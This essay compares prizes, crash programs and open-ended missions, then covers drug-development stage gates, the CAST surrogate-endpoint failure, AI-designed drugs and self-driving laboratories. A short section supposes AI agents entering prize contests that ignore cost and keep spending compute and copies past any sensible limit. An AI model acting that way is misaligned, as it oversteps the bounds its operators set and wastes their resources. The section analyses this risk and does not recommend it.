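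Zorina Khan's *Prestige and Profit*, which covers several thousand prizes from the Royal Society of Arts, is less encouraging. The society at first refused to reward patented inventions, and inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually chose patents instead. A sponsor that wants the best entrants therefore has to offer more than they could earn elsewhere, or let them keep their patents.

The evidence on very large prizes comes mostly from case studies. *Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) examined a $10 million contest for highly efficient cars and found that writing the specifications and running the contest were harder than economic theory had suggested, and that the theory poorly explained why teams enter. Challenge Works, which has an interest in promoting prizes, acknowledges that evidence on their causal effect is "still emerging", partly because every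 prize is so different.

Sponsors can also choose a target that companies are already pursuing. The X Prize Foundation offered $10 million for sequencing 100 human genomes quickly, accurately and at no more than $1,000 each. It cancelled the contest in 2013, before the test began, because companies were already driving costs down. Sponsors can make the opposite mistake by offering a prize when nobody can yet describe success. For example, no sponsor could have written a test for the biologist's question about fungus-farming ants.

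### When the entrant is an AI agent

A prize sets the target and sometimes the deadline, but entrants choose their own budget and most of their methods. This is usually safe with human teams, because they run out of money and have other things to do. An AI agent has such limits only if its operator sets them.

The size of the reward does roughly limit effort. In the example with a prize of 10, suppose AI cuts the cost of an attempt from 1 to 0.01. The best number of attempts rises to 16, at a total cost of 0.16. But rival entrants would keep joining until there were about 1,000. Together they would then be spending about 10, the full value of the prize, and would have no reason to spend more. A single operator running all the attempts would stop at 16, because further copies of its agent would mostly compete with one another.

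This limit depends on entrants weighing their costs against the reward. An agent that ignores this trade-off, like the broomstick filling its cauldron, would keep working past the limit. Even a fixed target, such as the 10% improvement in accuracy that Netflix set, might not stop it, because any further gain during the contest's final 30 days could decide the winner.

Contest rules can limit the methods entrants use. Netflix limited teams to one submission a week and kept the deciding scores secret, and Healthspan teams need regulatory approval for their trials. But sponsors write these rules mainly to keep the contest fair and legal. They have little reason to limit how much computing power entrants buy or how many copies of an agent they run, so the agent's operator would have to set those limits before entering.

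## Large technical projects compared with open-ended missions

A government that badly wants a result can plan and pay for the whole effort itself instead of offering a prize. The United States built the atomic bomb and landed people on the Moon this way. It also declared war on poverty and cancer, and both efforts continue more than half a century later.

The table compares four finished projects with three unfinished missions. The costs are in different years' dollars, so they show only roughly how large each effort was.

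| Effort | Target | Dates | Cost | What counted as done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A working atomic bomb | 1942–1946 | About $22 billion (2008 dollars) | A nuclear explosion |
| Apollo | A person on the Moon and safely back by the end of the 1960s | 1961–1972 | About $98 billion (2008 dollars) | The crew's return in July 1969 |
| Human Genome Project | The sequence of human DNA | 1990–2003 | About $2.7 billion (1991 dollars) | 99% of the gene-containing regions, at 99.99% accuracy |
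| Smallpox eradication | No more cases anywhere | 1967–1980 | About $300 million (dollars of the time) | Two years of searching without finding a case |
| War on cancer | The "conquest" of cancer | Since 1971 | More than $150 billion for the National Cancer Institute alone (each year's dollars) | Never settled |
| War on poverty | To relieve, cure and prevent poverty | Since 1964 | No agreed total; about $950 million authorized for the first year (1964 dollars) | Never settled |
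| Basic understanding of aging | To explain why bodies age | US institute founded in 1974 | No agreed total; the institute's 2024 budget was about $4.5 billion, mostly for dementia | Never settled |

Even for the finished projects, someone had to decide what would count as finished. The Human Genome Project left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't read, and another group completed the sequence in 2022. If the planners had insisted on a complete sequence, the project might have run almost 20 years longer.

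### What the finished projects had in common

Scientists already understood most of the theory behind each of these projects. Chemists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and by 1942 physicists had good reason to think a bomb would work. Apollo's engineers could calculate a path to the Moon with centuries-old physics.

The Manhattan Project still met large surprises. It paid for several ways of making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work. In 1944, its scientists learned that plutonium from reactors would start its chain reaction too early in the planned design. They dropped that design and reorganized the laboratory around another, but they knew what the new design had to do.

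In January 1971, President Nixon called for the same kind of effort against cancer that had split the atom and reached the Moon. The biologist Sol Spiegelman objected that this would be like trying to reach the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. His objection had merit, because scientists didn't identify the first mutated human cancer gene, a member of the RAS family, until 1982.

Having a single customer also helped. The Army wanted the bomb and NASA ran the Moon landings, so each could settle arguments about design and money. But a single customer seems less essential than the theory. Laboratories in six countries worked on the genome, and smallpox was still endemic in about 30 countries when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967. Both projects instead had a test that all the participants accepted.

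The smallpox campaign shows how much the choice of test matters. At first it relied heavily on vaccinating at least 80% of the population, a proxy for stopping the disease. Outbreaks continued in some places that had passed 80%, so the teams concentrated on finding every outbreak and vaccinating the people around it. They then judged their progress by the number of cases, which they wanted to bring to zero.

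The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in October 1977, about ten months after the campaign's ten-year deadline. Teams kept searching for two more years and offered rewards for reports of new cases. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. A medical aim can therefore have an end, but smallpox was unusually suited to eradication. It had no animal host, it caused a visible rash, and one vaccine worked against it everywhere. Most polio infections cause no symptoms, which makes the last cases much harder to find, and the polio campaign has missed its first deadline of 2000 by decades.

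### The Moon and the ghetto

In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could land people on the Moon couldn't fix the schools and poverty of its inner cities. Politics was part of his answer, but he also thought that people lacked the know-how, and that more money or better management wouldn't necessarily supply it. He noted in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011) that medicine had learned to prevent or cure many diseases that used to kill or cripple people, while people had made little progress in how to educate children.

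Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, turned this into advice in *Nature* in 2008. They compared childhood vaccination with teaching children to read. Both subjects have been researched extensively, as Hill notes in *Three rules for technological fixes*, but the research has led to much more useful innovation in vaccination. Sarewitz and Nelson proposed three rules for telling which problems technology can fix.

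Their first rule is that the technology should contain most of the link between cause and effect. A vaccine works in much the same way whoever gives the injection, while a reading method depends on the teacher, the child and the home. The second is that people should be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Doctors can agree on whether a child has measles more easily than teachers can agree on what it means to read well. The third is that research is most likely to be decisive when it improves an existing, standard technical core. The genome project, for example, mostly made an existing way of reading DNA faster and cheaper.

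The Manhattan Project fits the third rule badly, because nobody had built a nuclear weapon before. But it had a strong theory to work from, so the rule may be too strict when the theory is good enough. Aging research has neither a standard treatment to improve nor an agreed test, a difficulty XPRIZE faced with its Healthspan contest.

Poverty is a mixed case. If it means low income, sending people money reduces it directly. Social Security payments account for much of the fall in the official poverty rate among older Americans, from 35% in 1959 to about 10% in 2024. The rate for the whole population fell from 19% in 1964 to 10.6% in 2024. But President Johnson wanted to cure and prevent poverty, which depends on schools, jobs and families, and nobody has a standard method for improving those.

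According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, the rules are meant to help policymakers decide where to invest and what results to expect. They don't measure how important a problem is. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz later formalized them as a screening step within a wider process of choosing technologies and policies. That seems the right place for them, since a government that funded only problems that pass would fund vaccine improvements but not research on how children learn.

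### Reaching the target and serving the aim

A project can meet its target without achieving its purpose. When scientists announced a draft of the human genome in 2000, President Clinton predicted that it would revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most diseases. The Human Genome Project finished more than two years early, but the treatments came slowly and from other projects.

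Scientists had known the genetic cause of sickle cell disease since the 1950s, so the Human Genome Project didn't have to find it. After the project ended, researchers compared the DNA of many people and found a genetic switch that turns off the form of hemoglobin babies have before birth. Other scientists developed a way to edit genes, and two companies used both advances to develop a treatment that disables the switch. The FDA approved it in December 2023, 20 years after the genome project finished.

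The Manhattan Project lost its original purpose before it finished the bomb. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the project still tested its bomb in July. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left months earlier, when he learned that Germany had no serious bomb program, but almost nobody followed him. The leaders had found another use for the bomb in the war against Japan. A project with a stated target ends when it reaches that target, but someone still has to ask along the way whether the target is worth reaching.

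The war on cancer, by contrast, has made real progress without a defined endpoint. Adjusted for age, the US cancer death rate rose from about 199 per 100,000 people in 1971 to 215 in 1991, so for 20 years the mission appeared to be failing. By 2023 the rate had fallen to about a third below its peak, a decline that the American Cancer Society estimates has prevented 4.8 million deaths. The society still expected about 626,000 Americans to die of cancer in 2026.

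In 2024, researchers led by a team at the National Cancer Institute estimated that prevention, screening and treatment had together averted 5.9 million deaths from five common cancers between 1975 and 2020. Treatment accounted for 20% of these averted deaths. Prevention and screening accounted for the other 80%, mostly because people smoked less. Treatment mattered more for some other cancers, such as childhood leukemia.

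Much of the success therefore came from steps that people could plan and test separately, like cigarette taxes, Pap smears and particular drugs. Some of these steps were not part of the war on cancer. In 1964, seven years before that war began, the US Surgeon General had already warned that smoking causes lung cancer.

### What happens after success

NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing, at about 4.4% of federal spending. By 1975 that share was below 1%, and NASA's budget had fallen by about two-thirds after inflation. NASA cancelled the last three planned landings even though much of the hardware already existed. The agency survived by finding new projects, starting with the space shuttle in 1972, but Congress never again gave it as large a share of the federal budget.

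The Manhattan Project's laboratories outlasted the project. The Atomic Energy Commission took them over in 1947, and the Department of Energy (DOE) inherited them in 1977. The office that managed the US genome project became a permanent institute within NIH and still funds genetics research. Even smallpox eradication left some work to do, since laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold samples of the virus. An organization can outlast its project, but the end of the project gives a government an occasion to cut the organization's funding.

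Supporters of open-ended missions, such as the effort to end cancer, renew them with new slogans and dates. A 1970 resolution in Congress called for conquering cancer by 1976. In the 1980s, the National Cancer Institute aimed to halve the death rate by 2000, but the rate fell by only about 6%. In 2003, the institute's director set a goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. In 2022, President Biden set a goal of cutting the death rate by at least half in 25 years. *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, compares Nixon's war on cancer with President Obama's later initiative to end the disease, and asks whether such large commitments have brought proportionally large benefits.

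Biden's goal is testable, as was the goal for 2000, but missing the earlier goal changed little. A deadline limits a mission only if someone will stop or change the work when it passes. DARPA's managers can do that when a program misses a milestone, but politicians don't want to announce that the country has given up on fighting cancer.

### The Genesis Mission

The most prominent new mission is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, with DOE in charge. The order compared it to the Manhattan Project. The mission's main aim is to use AI to double American scientific productivity within a decade, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

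The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* originally listed 26 challenges, from nuclear cleanup to particle physics. In *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, the Institute for Progress (IFP) objected that the Manhattan Project had only one goal, and advised the department to choose a handful of challenges and set numerical targets for them. Instead, more agencies joined in July 2026, and the list in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* now has 33. These six show how much the goals vary.

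| Challenge | Stated goal | What a fair test would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Schedules at least twice as fast and operating costs cut by more than 50% | A deadline and a set of reactors for comparison |
| Electric grid | Decisions 20 to 100 times faster, with cost and reliability at least 10% better | A way to separate AI's effect from fuel prices and new demand |
| Drug development | Half the time within ten years and twice as many drug treatments | Starting figures for both |
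| Living systems | Biology as predictable as the physical sciences | A list of predictions and the accuracy required |
| Chronic disease | An understanding of its environmental and biological origins | A point at which the causes count as understood |
| Fundamental physics | AI that combines all the evidence and proposes new theories | A way to choose among theories that fit the data |

The first three goals are testable once someone specifies the missing details, but only parts of the last three could be. For instance, physicists would probably recognize a convincing answer about the nature of dark matter, which the physics challenge mentions, but nobody can set a date for finding one.

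The drug goal also conflates faster development with higher annual output. Suppose companies start 500 drug candidates a year and 10% succeed. They will produce 50 drugs a year whether each one takes ten years or five. Halving the time would get roughly 250 drugs to patients early, but output would then return to 50 a year. Permanently doubling annual output would require more candidates or fewer failures. Faster development might help by making each candidate cheaper, but speed and output need separate tests.

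It is even harder to test whether scientific productivity has doubled. The number of papers or patents would be a poor measure, especially when AI can help write both. Evaluators would have to judge what the results are worth. They would also have to estimate how productive science would have been without the mission, since companies are building AI for research anyway.

The work under these goals is much more bounded. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. In October, 12 teams won larger awards totaling $159 million, or about $13 million each. One team, led by the University of California San Diego, plans to make a database of RNA structures five times larger, which is easy for anyone to verify. Another, led by MIT, is meant to "dramatically accelerate" discoveries in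 particle physics, a goal that would need a number before anyone could check it.

Some of the original challenges also limited what AI systems may do. In one, AI agents would invent and test ways to purify plutonium, then pass the best options to scientists for review. Another called for approval gates and audit logs in an AI system that runs experiments at nuclear research facilities.

The mission as a whole has kept growing. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes contributions from more than 15 agencies. Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026) reports that companies have committed another $2.5 billion, largely in computing and access to AI models. Darío Gil, the mission's director, told Wilkinson that the mission is a "decade-long endeavor" and still limited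 by money. Zhang notes that Gil has also disputed reports that his office is diverting funds from other research.

Congress can still limit Genesis, as it limited NASA. Both chambers rejected the White House's $1.2 billion request for DOE's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft in November would cap Genesis work across three DOE offices at about $468 million. As of late November, Congress hadn't passed a budget for 2027. IFP wants Congress to ask for measurable outcomes and regular progress reports in return for more money. Congress could also have someone outside DOE choose the measures and check the results, as DARPA does with expMath.

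## How drug development turns a medical aim into a series of decisions

The Genesis Mission's goal is twice as many drug treatments in half the time. The drug industry already divides its work into limited steps, and at the end of each step someone decides whether to pay for the next. Robert Cooper, a product development researcher, described the general form of this process in 1990 and called it a "stage-gate" system. In each stage, a team does a fixed piece of work. At the gate that follows, managers compare the results with criteria they set beforehand, then continue the project, end it, put it on hold or send it back for more work.

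Drug companies usually write their criteria into a target product profile, which states how effective, safe and marketable a drug has to be. The profile turns an aim like treating lung disease into a standard that a drug can meet or miss. It takes a long time to find out whether a drug meets that standard. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of 14 years from the first idea to the launch, including eight to ten years between the first dose in a person and approval.

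### From a target to the pharmacy

A project usually starts with a target, such as the RAS protein in pancreatic cancer. Chemists test a large collection of compounds against it, often with robots, to find "hits", which show at least some activity. They choose the most promising hits as "leads" and alter them gradually to make them bind more tightly, reach the right tissue and interfere less with other molecules. The best version becomes the drug candidate. Researchers then test it in animals to look for toxic effects and help set a first dose for people.

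The company also needs permission to test the candidate in people. In the United States, it sends the FDA its animal data and trial plan, and may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. An ethics committee must also approve the trial. In China, the regulator approved 879 of 1,099 applications in 2020, according to *Quantitative evaluation and obstacle factor diagnosis of drug regulatory capacity in China*.

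| Stage | What goes in | Question at the gate | Who decides | What ends the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A molecule that seems to drive the disease | Would acting on it help patients? | Company managers | Weak evidence of a link to the disease |
| Hit | The target and a collection of compounds | Does anything act on the target? | Company managers | No usable hits |
| Lead | A few hits | Can chemists turn one into a drug? | Company managers | Faults that chemists can't remove |
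| Animal studies | One candidate | Is there a dose likely to be safe in people? | Company managers | Toxic effects near the useful dose |
| Permission | Animal data and a trial plan | Is the risk to participants acceptable? | Regulator and ethics committee | A refusal |
| Phase 1 | Usually a few dozen people, often healthy | What dose can people tolerate? | Company managers | Serious side effects |
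| Phase 2 | Dozens to hundreds of patients | Does it seem to work against this disease? | Company managers | Little or no effect |
| Phase 3 | Hundreds to thousands of patients | Does it beat a placebo or an existing treatment? | Company managers, with advice from independent monitors | No benefit, or harm |
| Approval | The full record | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | Regulator | A rejection |
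| Monitoring | Reports from doctors and patients, and further trials | Do they still? | Regulator and company | Withdrawal from sale |

The early gates are cheap and rely on distant proxies for what patients want, such as how tightly a compound binds to a protein. The later gates cost far more and use measures closer to what patients want. A company that pays for one stage at a time holds a series of real options, so it can stop at any gate if a rival's drug looks better or the money runs out. Monitoring is the only stage with no planned end, because it continues as long as the drug is on sale.

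### How many candidates one approval needs

Most candidates fail. *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, by the data company Norstella, gives success rates for 2014 to 2023. Multiplying these rates shows what happens to 1,000 candidates that enter phase 1.

| Gate | Share that pass | Candidates left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47% | 470 |
| Phase 2 | 28% | 132 |
| Phase 3 | 55% | 72 |
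| Approval | 92% | 67 |

About 15 candidates therefore enter phase 1 for each drug approved. For the stages before phase 1, *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* cites success rates of 51% for discovery and 69% for preclinical work. Combining these with Norstella's figures gives about 43 discovery projects for each approved drug, but this estimate is rough because the numbers come from different periods.

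Older estimates of success rates are higher. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, used 406,038 trial records on more than 21,000 compounds from 2000 to 2015. They found that 66% of programs passed phase 1, 58% passed phase 2 and 59% went from phase 3 to approval, while 13.8% succeeded overall. Multiplying the three phase rates gives 23% rather than 13.8% because the overall figure leaves out every program still running, whereas a running program that has reached phase 2 counts as a phase 1 success. Wong and colleagues also assumed that a drug in phase 3 had passed phase 2 even if they had no record of it, which may explain much of the gap between their phase 2 rate and Norstella's.

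Approval rates also vary widely around the average, depending on the disease. In the same study, 3.4% of cancer programs led to approval, compared with 33.4% of programs for vaccines against infectious diseases. A funder who judged cancer researchers by the vaccine rate would stop funding them far too early.

Norstella reports that the phase 1 success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in the latest three-year period. This is partly because companies increasingly use biomarkers, biological measurements such as the level of a protein in the blood, to find out early that a drug isn't having the desired effect. A lower phase 1 success rate can therefore mean that companies are stopping ineffective drugs sooner. But phase 3 success rates have fallen too, and by the time a drug fails in phase 3, its developer has already spent most of the money.

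### Better gates at AstraZeneca

Companies can try to improve the questions they ask at each gate. AstraZeneca had good reason to, because only 15% of its drugs passed phase 2 between 2005 and 2010, compared with 29% for the industry, according to BioPharma Dive. It began to change its research strategy in 2011. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) reviewed the earlier projects and set out the "5R" framework, which teams use to check whether a project has the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. For tissue, for instance, a team must show that enough of the drug reaches the place where it has to act.

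The company's success rate from choosing a candidate to completing phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. This reduced the number of candidates it needed for each success from 25 to about five.

It's hard to say how much of this the five questions caused. AstraZeneca started from an unusually bad period, so some recovery was likely anyway. *Six decades of evidence* points out that AstraZeneca also changed many things at once, including how it chose patients, measured biomarkers and tested for safety. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) adds that the figures cover well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug, where success is easier. Few drugs get from selection to the end of phase 3 in five years, so the later figure has to combine results from different drugs at different stages.

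AstraZeneca's record looks weaker over a longer period. Schuhmacher and colleagues divided the number of new drugs approved between 2006 and 2022 by the number of active ingredients each company tested in people. AstraZeneca's rate was 13.2%, slightly below the average of 14.3% for 18 large companies. That period includes some of the bad years, so the result doesn't rule out a real improvement. Pfizer's phase 2 success rate also rose, from 19% to 53%, when it started using biomarkers to make decisions, according to *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials*. Better questions probably helped both companies, but neither ran the old gates alongside the new ones for comparison.

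### When the proxy improves and patients die

Even a better test for deciding whether to continue developing a drug fails if it measures the wrong thing. Trials sometimes judge a drug by a proxy, which researchers call a surrogate endpoint. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the classic example of a surrogate endpoint failing badly.

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and cardiologists thought, plausibly, that the beats could trigger a fatal rhythm. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats very well. The FDA approved one of these drugs, flecainide, in 1985 for a more dangerous rhythm disorder. But nobody had shown that suppressing the extra beats kept people alive.

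CAST began in 1987 to find out. Eligible patients had suffered a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*. Moskowitz explains in *The Immortal Killifish Problem* that the researchers first gave patients the drugs and enrolled only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to flecainide, the similar drug encainide, or a placebo.

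After an average of ten months, 43 patients on the two drugs had died from an abnormal heart rhythm, compared with 16 on placebo. Deaths from all causes were 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The researchers stopped both drugs after an interim analysis in 1989 revealed the harm. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that they tested a third drug in a second trial, which also ended early because more patients on that drug were dying.

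These drugs had suppressed extra beats in every patient before the comparison began, so they had already succeeded by the proxy measure. Suppose an AI system had searched millions of compounds for the one that suppressed the most extra beats. Moskowitz points out that a perfect optimizer could have ranked encainide and flecainide as outstanding candidates. A compound with an even higher score might have killed more people. Both drugs block the channels that let sodium into heart cells, which slows the electrical signal. In a damaged heart, a slower signal can itself start a fatal rhythm.

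The mistake was assuming that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. Counting beats more accurately could not have exposed it, because that required comparing deaths among treated patients with deaths in an untreated group. A better model of the heart might have led doctors to suspect the mistake sooner, and AI could help in this way, but they would still have needed the trial to know.

Proxies are still necessary, and they can be accurate, as they were in the daraxonrasib trial. But evidence that a proxy works for one kind of drug may not apply to another kind, because that drug can change the same measurement through a different mechanism and have other effects.

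### AI-designed drugs reach phase 3

AI has so far made its clearest difference near the start of the pipeline. The best-known case is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. It took about 18 months to get from the target to a drug candidate, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. A phase 1 trial then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people.

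The phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that researchers randomly assigned them to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, on top of their usual treatment. The trial mainly tested whether patients could tolerate the drug. It also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters in patients on the highest once-daily dose, 60 milligrams, and fell by 20.3 milliliters in those on placebo.

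The result was encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual patients could have shifted the averages a lot. Lung capacity is also a proxy for what patients want, which is to breathe comfortably and live longer, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. A larger trial is the right response to such a result. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had given the first patient a dose in phase 3, and called the trial the first of its kind for a drug from generative AI.

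Zasocitinib, another drug with computational origins, is further along. Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger designed the psoriasis pill using physics simulations and machine learning, and the drugmaker Takeda later bought it. In a phase 3 comparison, it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients by week 16, compared with 14% for a rival pill. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The rival pill already acted on the same target, TYK2, so zasocitinib's results provide little evidence about whether AI can find new ways to treat a disease. Rentosertib is the harder test because its target was new as well.

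Only a few drugs have gone that far, so the best figures on AI's overall effect cover the earlier phases. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled programs at small companies passed phase 1 over the latest three years, a much higher rate than for comparable programs without AI. In phase 2 they did about as well as the others, and too few had finished phase 3 to compare. The sample was small. Across the industry, success rates hadn't changed and development had slowed, partly because trials took longer to enroll patients.

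These results fit the idea that AI is better at designing well-behaved molecules than at identifying which targets matter. This difference affects how many trials each approval takes. If the phase 1 success rate in Norstella's figures rose from 47% to 75% and nothing else changed, one approval would need about nine candidates instead of 15, but it would still need about seven phase 2 trials because just as many drugs would fail there. Doubling the phase 2 success rate to 56% instead would cut the number of candidates to seven or eight and the number of phase 2 trials to three or four.

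### Abandoning drugs that would have worked

Every decision point also screens out some drugs that work. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidates work. In phase 2, 80% of the drugs that work pass, and so do 10% of those that don't. In phase 3, the corresponding rates are 90% and 2.5%. A phase 2 trial costs 1 unit, and a phase 3 trial costs 10.

| | Phase 2, then phase 3 | Phase 3 for every candidate |
|---|---|---|
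| Phase 3 trials | 17 | 100 |
| Working drugs approved | 7.2 | 9 |
| Useless drugs approved | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Total cost | 270 | 1,000 |
| Cost per working drug | 38 | 111 |

On average, the phase 2 gate rejects nearly two working drugs that phase 3 would have found. Yet a company with a budget of 1,000 could put about 370 candidates through both gates and end up with 27 working drugs instead of nine. It can be strict because medicine has many other candidates to try. An open-ended aim therefore makes firm limits on each project easier to justify, since the money and patients freed by one failure can go to the next candidate.

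That argument weakens when there are few candidates. For a rare disease with a single promising drug, rejecting it by mistake may mean another decade without a treatment, so the gate should be more lenient. The argument also weakens when a company stops development for reasons unrelated to patients. *Opportunities and challenges of implementing Pharmacogenomics in cancer drug development* attributes 22% of phase 3 failures to commercial causes such as bankruptcy, and some of those drugs may have worked.

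Even a correct decision to stop can be applied too broadly. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that after CAST, guidelines warned against flecainide and related drugs for people with forms of heart disease that the trial had not studied. Later trials excluded these patients, so doctors had little chance to learn whether the warning was right for that group.

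Companies can recover some of these losses by keeping good records and letting others reopen old projects. In *What goes up…*, Nicholls (2018) suggested that AI could search abandoned projects for missed opportunities, a task that fits easily within a budget and a deadline. Any drug it found would have to go through the gates again, and the company would need a new reason to expect a different result.

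## Automated laboratories that search a fixed set of experiments

Drug companies have long used robots to test compounds, but people usually decide what the robots test next. In a self-driving laboratory, software makes that decision.

Automated search through a fixed set of experiments is about as close to a purely bounded task as research gets. People first choose the materials, the range of each variable (such as temperature) and the measurement that will count as success. These choices define the search space. A statistical model predicts the result of each possible experiment and estimates how far off the prediction might be. A rule then uses the predictions to pick an experiment, robots run it, and the software updates the model with the result. The loop repeats until the budget runs out or the results stop improving.

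### How the software picks the next experiment

A common method is Bayesian optimization, which suits experiments that are expensive and whose results nobody can calculate beforehand. It typically models the results with a Gaussian process, which represents each unknown result by a bell curve and assumes that similar experiments give similar results.

Suppose chemists want the highest yield from a reaction that they can run at any temperature from 100°C to 150°C. Before the first experiment, the model predicts a yield of 50% at every temperature, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. It assumes that the results at two temperatures d degrees apart have a correlation of

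r = exp(−d²/800).

The correlation is 0.97 for temperatures five degrees apart but only 0.14 for temperatures 40 degrees apart. The chemists run the reaction at 100°C and get a yield of 60%. If we ignore measurement error, the model's prediction for a temperature d degrees away becomes 50 + 10r, with a standard deviation of 10√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation at that distance. The model now predicts almost 60% with little uncertainty close to 100°C, but far away its prediction is still about 50% and nearly as uncertain as before.

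The most widely used rule picks the experiment with the highest expected improvement. This is the average amount by which the experiment would beat the best result so far, counting any worse result as zero. If b is the best result so far, m is the prediction and s is its standard deviation, then

EI = (m − b)Φ(z) + sφ(z), where z = (m − b)/s.

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) credits the rule to a 1998 paper by Jones and colleagues. A higher prediction or more uncertainty increases the expected improvement. The table compares three candidates for the chemists' second experiment.

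| Temperature | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 60% | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105°C | 59.7% | 2.5 points | 45% | 0.84 points |
| 120°C | 56.1% | 8.0 points | 31% | 1.59 points |
| 140°C | 51.4% | 9.9 points | 19% | 1.05 points |

The safe choice, 105°C, is the most likely to set a new record, but that record would beat the old one by less than two points on average. A new record is much less likely at 140°C, the uncertain choice, but would beat the old one by about 5.5 points on average, enough to give 140°C a higher expected improvement than 105°C. The rule ranks 120°C above both.

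The chemists also need to know when to stop. Running a fixed number of experiments or waiting for a plateau can end the search too early or waste money. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adapts Weitzman's rule for opening boxes to experiments whose results are correlated. The search stops when no experiment's expected improvement is worth its cost. In the example, the highest expected improvement in the range is about 1.6 points of yield, so the chemists should stop if another experiment would cost more than that gain is worth to them.

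Xie and colleagues proved that, with a suitable way of picking experiments, this rule does at least as well on average as stopping after the first experiment. The guarantee is modest, but many other combinations failed to match it in their tests. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) explains that expected improvement assumes the main benefit of an experiment is a better result at the point tested, so it ignores most of the value of information about other points.

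### A robot chemist and the A-Lab

Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020), in *A mobile robotic chemist*, used Bayesian optimization to direct a robot that moved around a laboratory and operated the instruments. The robot searched for better mixtures of ingredients for a catalyst that uses light to produce hydrogen from water. It ran 688 experiments in eight days, in a search space with ten variables. If each variable had only five settings, testing every combination at that rate would take more than 300 years.

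The best mixtures were six times as active as the ones the search began with. That is a large gain for eight days' work, but it doesn't show how the mixtures compare with the best existing catalyst.

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had the more ambitious goal of making new compounds. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that it had made 41 of the 58 it attempted, in 17 days. The targets came from a database of compounds predicted by calculations to be stable. For each target, software trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make it. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured the product by X-ray diffraction, which gives a pattern that depends on how the atoms are arranged. If the target made up no more than half of the product, another program used the failed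 reactions to choose a new recipe. The lab stopped working on a target when it made up more than half of the product or when the recipes ran out.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They checked the 36 samples the A-Lab team had classed as full successes and found errors in the analysis of 35. In 18 cases, the proposed structure matched the X-ray data very badly.

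The most common error, in 24 cases, came from calculations that assumed each element has its own positions in the crystal. In real materials, two elements often share the same positions at random. The A-Lab had probably made known, disordered materials and identified them as new, ordered ones. Five of its compounds were related to Naples yellow, a pigment with variants that the ancient Egyptians used.

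Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, replied in December 2023 that a person could certainly analyze the samples better. In a post quoted by Chemistry World (2024), he wrote that the team had aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could do without such help. In the team's later *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They also reanalyzed the X-ray data by hand, and reviewers checked the work. The reanalysis confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive.

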